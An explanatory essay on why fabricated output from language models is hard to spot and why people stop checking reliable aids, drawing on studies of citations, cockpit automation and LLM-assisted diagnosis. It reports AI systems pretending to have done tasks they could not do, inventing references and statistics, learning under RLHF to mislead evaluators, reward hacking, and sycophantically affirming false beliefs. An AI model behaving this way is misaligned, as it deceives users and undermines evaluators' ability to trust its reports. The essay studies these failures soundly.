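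OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, after removing identifying details. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra's responses contained errors substantially less often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and were significantly less likely to repeat the reported error. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model does little reasoning before it replies. In describing the test, OpenAI doesn't say whether the models could search the web. Because every conversation had already led a model into error, OpenAI expects the error rates to be much higher than in normal use. They are a fair way to compare Astra with Sol, but they don't measure what share of Astra's everyday answers are false.

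## Why a polished fabrication is hard to notice

Readers usually judge a statement first by its wording and form, since that takes no extra work. They notice clean grammar, names, dates and figures, and a format that fits the kind of text, such as a court citation with a docket number. They also respond to a confident tone, length and cited sources.

These cues work fairly well for human authors because a person usually needs knowledge or effort to produce polished writing. Someone who can give a drug trial's patient numbers, comparison group and length of follow-up has probably read the trial. A bluffer tends to stay vague, misuse a technical term or get the format of a reference wrong. A determined fraudster can fake all of this, but few people would go to that trouble over a minor point.

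A language model can write a false reference as easily as a true one, so both come out equally polished. For example, models invented tidy, false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation.

Models can fake the signs of work in the same way. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves et al., 2025) examined 450 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which the user seemed to assume an ability that the assistant lacked, such as opening a web page. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of them, and in some of the others it pretended to comply. Among the most common misconceptions, refusals were rarest where compliance was easiest to fake. When a person summarizes a web page, the summary is decent evidence that they opened it, but a summary from these assistants was no evidence at all because they had no web access.

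### What a cue is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how far a cue should change a reader's mind. It is the share of true statements that have the cue, divided by the share of false statements that have it:

LR = P(cue | true) / P(cue | false)

The reader multiplies the odds that the statement is true by this ratio:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × LR

To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of a model's statements on some subject are true, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Suppose also that a specific, correctly formatted detail appears in 95% of the true statements and 93% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02, so seeing this detail raises the odds to 4.09 to 1 and the probability that the statement is true from 80% to 80.3%.

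With a human author, the same detail might appear in 95% of true statements and only 40% of false ones. That ratio of about 2.4 raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. A reader who learned from human writing to trust detail, and does the same with a model, will feel much surer than the evidence warrants.

Adding more cues of the same kind helps very little. Six independent cues, each with a ratio of 1.02, would raise the probability only to 82%. Real cues add even less, because a model that gets the grammar right nearly always gets the format and tone right too.

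Verification is much more informative. If a legal database contains 98% of genuine decisions, and a search wrongly seems to confirm 1% of invented ones, finding a decision multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 98. Odds of 4 to 1 become 392 to 1, a probability of 99.7%.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

Real readers do only slightly better than the 95%-and-93% example suggests. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level or short-answer trivia. They read the model's answer and explanation but did not see its confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

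The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal probabilities therefore held much information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

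A reader who relied only on the cue that appeared in 95% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones would score 0.51, counting ties as half. To reach 0.59 with a single yes-or-no cue, a reader would need one that appeared in, for example, 95% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones. The participants used information about as useful as that, either from the text or from their own knowledge.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right from wrong. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. (Both figures are lower than in the first experiment,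 probably because the researchers assigned phrases such as "I am sure" regardless of how sure the model was.)

One suggested explanation is that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer, which is the same process as snowballing. The reader sees an argument for the answer, and a model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

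The participants were not specialists. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at spotting wrong answers about it. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, so this result doesn't show how well a cardiologist would spot wrong answers about cardiology.

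The researchers also chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Current models would get many more right, which would leave fewer errors to find but wouldn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to see.

Experience in evaluating answers may not be enough either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also tended to merge criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The study is largely interpretive, so it is better evidence that this shift happens than of how large it is.

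### Citations that few readers check

Citations are there for readers to check, but they can raise trust even when nobody checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. Depending on the group, participants saw zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse moved over them. Some participants got addresses from a web search on the answer, and others got ones picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

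On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 for answers with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%), and hovering showed them only the page's address, not its contents.

After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Random citations therefore still raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The researchers conclude that even irrelevant citations raise trust.

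The estimate for random citations is hard to interpret, though. People who never moved the mouse saw the same small numbers in both groups, so they could not react to the randomness. If only one answer in ten got a check, each checked answer would have had to lose more than 2.5 points to bring the average down by 0.27. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, roughly half a point below the average for all cited answers. Much of the gap between the two groups may be due to chance differences between the people in them. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

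People who checked a citation gave lower trust ratings, but the study can't show whether checking reduced their trust or whether they checked because they had doubts. Seeing an irrelevant address did not lower their trust in later answers. Because the experiment did not record whether GPT-4's answers were true, it shows that citations are persuasive but not how many errors they helped to hide.

### Four fabrications, from easier to harder

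Some fabrications take much more work to expose than others. In a fictional example, a model writes that Moreau and Lind found in 2017 that posters raised hand-washing on hospital wards by 23%, and quotes them as calling posters "the cheapest measure we tried". This could be false in at least four ways. The ranking below is an inference from what each check requires, and the amounts of effort are rough estimates.

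| What is false | Check that exposes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | Search for the authors and title in a library catalogue or citation index | A minute or two and no subject knowledge |
| The paper exists, but the quotation is not in it | Search the full text for a few distinctive words | Several minutes, plus access to the full text |
| The paper exists but does not support the claim | Read the methods and results and compare them with the claim | Perhaps half an hour and some subject knowledge |
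| The number is wrong and has no source attached | Find the original data, or redo the calculation | Anything from minutes to days |

A nonexistent source is the most blatant of the four and the easiest to expose, because a reader can search for it. The main risk is a near match. A model may combine real authors with a real journal and a title close to one of theirs, and a hurried reader who finds the similar paper may take it as confirmation. A paper is the cited source only if its title, authors, year and journal all match the citation.

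A search for Moreau and Lind's paper can confirm that it exists, but not that a quotation attributed to it is real. Finding the paper may even make the reader more confident in an invented quotation. Searching the full text will show whether the quotation is there, unless the original is in another language or the only copy is a poor scan. In those cases, a text search can miss a genuine quotation.

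When the cited source is real but does not support the claim, there may be no invented words to search for. The paper might report a 23% rise in school canteens rather than hospital wards, or a rise that disappeared after a month. The reader has to understand both the claim and the paper well enough to see the mismatch. Oliveira and colleagues write that superficially plausible citations can conceal deeper distortions of meaning.

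If the model gives a source for its number, the reader can look for the number there, which takes about as much work as checking a quotation. Without a source, the reader has nothing specific to look up. The correct figure might be 13%, but 23% looks just as reasonable, and a search may turn up several other figures, each correct for a different year, country or definition. People had trouble noticing wrong numbers long before language models. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research on spreadsheet users, who were far more likely to accept a wrong value as correct than to reject a correct value as wrong.

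The fabrications people hear about most may not be the ones that most often go unnoticed. Anyone can show that a court decision doesn't exist, but it takes a lawyer who has read a real decision to show that it doesn't support an argument.

### Whether training on approval makes errors more convincing

Pretraining alone makes falsehoods fluent. Some researchers argue that RLHF also makes them more persuasive, because the raters who compare answers respond to the same cues as other readers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that hedges. A reward model trained to predict these choices would then pass the preference on to the language model.

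Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect with two small models. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and ten students to judge computer programs. The first group had three minutes per passage to decide which of two answers was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in that time. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

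RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made evaluators accept more of the models' errors. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one case, the model used fabricated statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and the evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

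These numbers no longer look reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

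Chandna and colleagues do not question the general idea that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They reran only one experiment, so the other results are in doubt but not refuted. The mechanism is still plausible, but the size of its effect in current models is unknown.

A fabrication is also hard to notice when the reader already believes it. Models tend to affirm what the user seems to believe even when it is false, a tendency called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this to the preference data. If raters favour answers that match the premise of a question, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and training the language model on that reward can amplify the tendency. Ding and colleagues found that people gave higher trust ratings to answers on political questions. They suspect that people often phrased these questions to fit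 what they already thought.

### Readers who do notice

Some readers catch fabrications without looking anything up. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used such tools, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations. Of this group, 58% said they noticed the errors because the content was poor, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One person wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense", and another that they were "inconsistent or simply wrong".

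Readers who know the subject can check an answer against something other than the text. MG's invented friend fooled a radiologist but would probably not have fooled MG's family. A pharmacist may likewise know that a dose is ten times too high, however well the sentence is written. Contradictions within an answer also help, since a reader can see them without knowing the subject. Participants in the survey often said they relied on such quick judgements when they didn't know enough to assess an answer or had no practical way to check it.

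But a survey like this can count only the fabrications that people noticed. Its percentages describe how people recognised those errors, so we can't use them to estimate what share went unnoticed. Anyone completely taken in would have reported no problem, and 14% of users were not sure whether they had ever been affected. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Ryser and colleagues also found that some participants who said they always verified the output admitted relying uncritically on summaries.

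Likelihood ratios help explain how a specialist's unease can be useful even if most errors don't cause it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialist feels uneasy about 30% of a model's false statements and 3% of its true ones. If the odds that a statement is true start at 4 to 1, unease multiplies them by 0.1, and the probability falls from 80% to 29%. A lack of unease multiplies the starting odds by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, and the probability rises only to 85%.

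Unease is therefore a strong reason to check a statement, but a lack of unease is only a weak reason to skip the check. One participant reported verifying answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". In the example, a specialist with that habit would check few true statements but leave 70% of the false ones unchecked.

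## Why people check a reliable aid less

A reader who can't tell that a statement is false can still catch the error by checking routinely. But people tend to let these checks lapse when an aid is usually right. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found this in simulated cockpits.

Checking declines gradually. Suppose an accountant starts using software that reads invoices and fills in the amounts. For the first month she compares every amount with the invoice and finds no mistakes. She comes to trust the software and turns her attention to other work that is waiting. By the fourth month she compares one amount in ten. If the software then reads 1,800 as 7,800, she probably skips that invoice and never learns of the mistake. If she counts unchecked invoices as correct, the software seems to make a tenth of the errors it makes, which gives her even less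 reason to check.

### An imperfect aid in a simulated cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, gives the details. The 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and others when a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events.

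All participants had the same gauges and map, and half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers warned participants that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
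| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3%. (The NASA report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average it reports implies 59%.) The aided group also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the gauge or map that contradicted each one was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. A participant who missed a gauge event had little chance of finding out, because the gauge returned to a safe reading after ten seconds if nobody pressed the button.

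Across all 100 events in the experiment reported in the 1999 article, participants with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The article's abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true only of those 12 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as an alarming sign about cockpit design. The experiment shows that an aid can create errors people would not otherwise make, but it gives no reason to remove the aid.

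### Steady reliability and competing work

In a 1993 paper on automation-induced "complacency", Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked participants to detect the failures of an automated monitoring system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

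Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on both the aid's steady record and other work competing for attention. An editor with an hour to check one summary may be less prone to it than a doctor who reads a summary between two patients, even if the same software wrote both.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey combined research from aviation, medicine and the military into a single account of complacency and automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises their conclusion that both are problems of how people allocate attention, and that people skip independent checks most often under cognitive load. On this account, even people who are neither lazy nor in awe of computers can miss an aid's errors. A pilot whose eyes are on the joystick task won't see a gauge turn red if the aid fails to alert her, or notice that the gauge is normal if the aid wrongly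 reports a fault.

How bad the problem gets also depends on workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how clearly displays show what it is doing, according to *Humans and Automation*, a paper on how people use and misuse automated systems. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when the aid labels a case normal, because the clinician then has nothing to follow up.

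Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed research on clinical decision support in 2012. According to Liu and Gao's summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), incorrect advice led clinicians into commission errors, and the outcome depended on how the advice was presented and how much effort users put into verifying it. A single error rate is unlikely to apply across all settings. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs.

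Experience helps in some settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, so even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong unusually often, so these percentages don't predict error rates in a clinic.

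Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Pilots who are confident in their own monitoring seem less prone to complacency, but they also make less use of automation to manage their workload.

### Whether a second person helps

A second person should help if the two people make mistakes independently. If each missed 31% of the events that an aid fails to announce, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

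Skitka tested whether two-person crews do better than individuals on a shorter version of the flight task. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in crews. In each crew, one student flew the aircraft and pressed the buttons. The other helped to monitor it while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. The study was published as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000).

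Two people who share a screen and an aid are not independent checks, because the aid fails both of them at the same moment and both have other work to do. Having a partner can also make people try less hard. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes as people working alone. Still, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the second person made no difference, and a co-pilot who had no multiplication problems to solve might have caught more.

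The researchers also varied the training and the display. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no detectable effect. Telling participants that they must verify each instruction didn't significantly reduce errors either. But participants who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. None of these measures significantly changed the number of unannounced events that people missed, perhaps because such events, unlike wrong instructions, give people no occasion to check.

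### Why people skip the check

One explanation is that people believe the machine is better than the alternatives, but Skitka's participants evidently didn't believe this in any simple form. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. On average, they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

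Participants who thought the aid improved their accuracy made more errors, and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. Belief that the aid often gave wrong instructions had a correlation of −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. The report's text describes the most trusting participants as making the fewest errors, but its table shows the opposite. Participants answered the questions about trust after the flights, so some may have inferred their trust from how they had just behaved.

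Another possibility is that people see the contrary evidence but discount it because it doesn't come from the computer. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport varying. On a scale from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), their average score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the students mostly followed it. Averages were also close to zero in scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant.

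Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to check the other information, rather than because they check it and discount it. That fits the flight experiments, but the scenarios removed the conditions that seem to cause the errors. The students didn't have to steer while reading, and the instructions spelled out the conflict. They could weigh the evidence properly when someone showed it to them, but they might not take it in as well during a busy flight, even if they glanced at the right gauge.

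The radiologists had to look at the mammogram to rate it, so the evidence against a wrong suggestion was in front of them. They may have searched the image less thoroughly, or they may have seen the relevant features and interpreted them to fit the suggestion. Their final ratings don't show which happened, but recordings of where they looked could help separate not looking from looking without taking in what they saw.

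The scenarios also showed a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor. The average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight experiments, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges usually implied that none was needed. Some of the commission errors may reflect a readiness to act rather than deference to a computer.

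The flight data give only limited support to the idea that people check a reliable aid less to save effort. People with the aid found the task as difficult as people without it and reported trying just as hard. The aid also didn't free enough attention to measurably improve their joystick performance on the main task. They might still have saved small amounts of effort without noticing.

People may also feel that monitoring has become the machine's job. Participants who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and about 0.6 for commission errors. Experiments that assign responsibility are better evidence because they don't depend on what people say afterwards. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, reports that making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in flight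 simulations.

These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence is strongest that people check too little when their attention is divided, and responsibility seems to affect how much they check. The idea that people generally believe computers know best has the least support.

### When checking less is the right choice

Attention is limited, so a person who checks a reliable aid less may be using it well. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability p, a check catches an error with probability d, an uncaught error costs L and a check costs c. The check is worthwhile when:

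p · d · L > c

Suppose an uncaught error takes an hour to fix and a two-minute check catches 90% of errors (these numbers are invented). If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves 5.4 minutes on average. If it is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves only 1.1 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so it isn't worth making. Someone who stops checking when the error rate falls from 10% to 2% has made a good decision, even though every later error will get through. But if an error took 100 hours to fix, each check would save 108 minutes on average even at the 2% rate, and the person should keep checking.

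A missed error therefore doesn't prove bias, which here means departing from the amount of checking that gives the best result overall. Parasuraman and colleagues' findings could even be signs of good judgement. Past performance is a better guide to how the automation will perform next when its reliability is constant, so checking is worth more when reliability varies. It also makes sense for people to monitor closely when they have nothing else to do.

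The radiologists' trust may have been reasonable at first too. For someone with no earlier information, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). After ten correct suggestions out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92%. After that, the suggestions were right only 70% of the time. Unless the radiologists could tell which suggestions were wrong, they had no way to learn that the system had become less reliable.

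The 1999 experiment is harder to explain as good judgement. The gauges were accurate and on the same screen, and checking one took a glance. Watching the gauges less also didn't measurably improve participants' performance on the joystick task. If they had kept their 83 correct responses on the ordinary events and handled the other 12 as well as the unaided group did, they would have scored about 95 instead of 89. The extra glances might have caused mistakes elsewhere, but it would have taken about six to cancel that gain.

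Even this doesn't prove bias, because nobody told the participants how much a missed event mattered compared with a drift off target. To prove it, a study has to set those values, for example with points or money, and give people a fair chance to learn how often the aid is wrong. It then has to record how often they check and compare this with the rate that would earn the most. Counting missed errors isn't enough, since a person can check at the best rate and still miss some. The study also needs an unaided group working on the same items, to separate errors the aid causes from errors people would make anyway.

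The objection does not remove the practical problem. An amount of checking that is sensible for an aid that is wrong 2% of the time becomes too little if the error rate or the stakes rise, and a person who has stopped checking may not notice either change.

### Giving up on an aid after it errs

People can also rely on an aid too little. *Humans and Automation* calls this disuse and attributes it mostly to false alarms. Designers often cause false alarms by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem it is meant to detect is.

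Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 inspections. An alarm detects 99% of faults and sounds in 1% of inspections without one. In 100,000 inspections, it sounds for 99 real faults and 999 times when there is no fault, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who responds to each one soon learns that the effort is usually wasted. But if she switches the alarm off, she loses a device that catches nearly every fault.

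People notice a false alarm because they go to look and find nothing, but they may never discover a fault that the aid missed. They can therefore overestimate its false alarms and underestimate its misses. They may abandon an aid whose mistakes are obvious but harmless and keep relying on one whose mistakes are rare, serious and hard to see.

Low trust doesn't guarantee more checking either. Skitka's participants underrated the aid, yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Someone who complains that the software always makes things up may still accept its next answer when a deadline is close.

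A visible error on one task can also put people off using an aid for another. Someone who sees a language model miscount the letters in a word may decide not to use it for summarising, which it does much better.

### What changes when the aid is a language model

The flight simulator's aid dealt with a short list of events and advised pressing one of a few buttons. A language model can answer almost any request, and a single reply may contain dozens of claims, so the user has to first decide which ones need checking. Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is no fixed list of what the reply should cover.

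Checking a language model's answer also takes more effort. A participant in the flight experiment could compare the aid's instruction with an accurate gauge a few centimetres away. A lawyer who wants to check a citation has to leave the conversation, find the decision and read it. By the inequality above, more effort per check justifies fewer checks unless the stakes are also higher, as they often are in legal or medical work.

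Unlike the flight aid, a language model usually gives reasons for its advice. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible. Liu and Gao cite some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A worked calculation that the user can follow line by line may therefore help her catch an error.

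Fluent output plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *Black Box Warning* predicts that language models in clinical decision support will lead doctors into errors of commission. The flight experiments and the mammogram study support this prediction, though the aids in them gave brief instructions or suggested categories rather than paragraphs of explanation.

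A language model's reliability also varies across topics, in a way that users can't easily see. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability were better at detecting its failures. But a person who mostly asks a model about common subjects will get a long run of good answers, and she may then trust it just as much on a question about an obscure judge. Okumura points out that a model gives advice in many fields in the same voice, and that users who can't verify claims in a particular field have limited means of assessing that advice.

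A usually reliable system may give no warning when it receives an input unlike its training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this problem in diagnostic software, which may continue to make confident wrong predictions, such as a low risk of cancer, rather than "fail safely". A busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. A language model that confabulates also gives wrong answers confidently and without warning.

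## Experiments with wrong answers from language models

Researchers have run several experiments on how people respond to wrong answers from language models. Some plant errors in the model's advice, while others choose questions that the model gets wrong.

### Doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. Half the doctors got the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into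 three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the plan registered before the trial, required each doctor to give three likely diagnoses for a case, the findings for and against them, a first choice, and up to three next steps. Each part earned points, so a doctor who chose the wrong diagnosis could still get a reasonable score.

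Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap is 11.6 points, but the researchers report a difference of 14.0 points, from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences in the data. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance could have put more of the stronger doctors in the group with planted errors. Their skill would then have hidden part of the errors' effect, and the adjustment would correct for that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, and the unadjusted gap is well within it. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% without planted errors and 76.1% with them, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

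The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than these figures. The registered plan compares the groups case by case, which suggests that the averages cover all six cases, including three that were the same for everyone. If the planted errors did not lower scores on those three, the gap on the altered cases would be about 23 points unadjusted and 28 adjusted. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as they would if participants did badly on some cases and normally on others.

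Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice. The gap between the groups includes both the harm from the errors and the help that only one group received on three cases. Separating the two effects would require a third group that works without the model.

### Trick questions and an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included such a group. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a question of this kind, a notebook and a pen might cost $2.20 together, with the notebook costing $2 more than the pen. Many people would answer that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

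In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. A hidden instruction made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each question, with a short explanation each time. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include questions on which people never opened the chat.

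Right answers raised accuracy by about 25 points, and wrong ones lowered it by about 14 (the abstract gives 15). Without the group that worked alone, the researchers would have seen only a gap of 39.5 points between right and wrong advice. About a third of that gap was harm from wrong answers, and the rest was benefit from right ones. The proportions could be different for the Pakistani doctors, but their 14-point difference must also combine harm and benefit.

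As in the 1999 flight experiment, people with the faulty aid did better overall. The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is 51%, about five points better than working alone. If q is the share of questions that the assistant answers correctly, having it improves accuracy when:

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8

This gives q > 0.36. An assistant that is right on 95% of such questions would bring people's accuracy to about 69% if they used it in the same way. They would still get most of the other 5% wrong, which matters more if those errors do serious harm.

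Press accounts put the share of wrong answers that people accepted at either 73% or 80%, and both figures come from the paper. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat on a question where it was wrong followed its answer 79.8% of the time. The 73.2% figure pools all three experiments, including a group that Shaw and Nave paid for right answers and told after each question whether they had got it right. That group accepted 57.9% of wrong answers, which lowers the average. Both figures exclude questions where people didn't open the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such questions.

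Neither percentage measures how many errors the assistant caused, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to give anyway. Those who worked alone got more than half the questions wrong. If we assign the whole 14-point loss to the questions on which people opened the chat, the loss on those questions is about 27 points. By this estimate, of every 100 wrong answers that people looked at, they followed 80, but only about 27 replaced an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the other 53 cases, the assistant mostly confirmed a mistake. An invented court decision is different, because a lawyer working without the model would be unlikely to invent the same one.

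The paper has less evidence on confidence than summaries of it suggest. In the first experiment, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, and people without it at 65.3%. But each person gave one rating for the whole test, so the ratings don't show how sure people were of any particular wrong answer. People rated their confidence after each question only in the third experiment. Their average confidence was 82.2% with the assistant and 77.5% without it, and whether the assistant was right or wrong made no significant difference.

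### Time limits, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people answered seven questions, six with the assistant and one, placed at random, without it. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced accuracy on the question without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when the assistant was wrong.

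In that experiment, people under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often. On the questions where they consulted the assistant, they followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people without a time limit. But in the pooled analysis, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than usual. Some probably ran out of time, which the researchers scored as a wrong answer. For this task, there is less support for the idea that time pressure makes people defer to the assistant than for the idea that it keeps them from finding a better answer.

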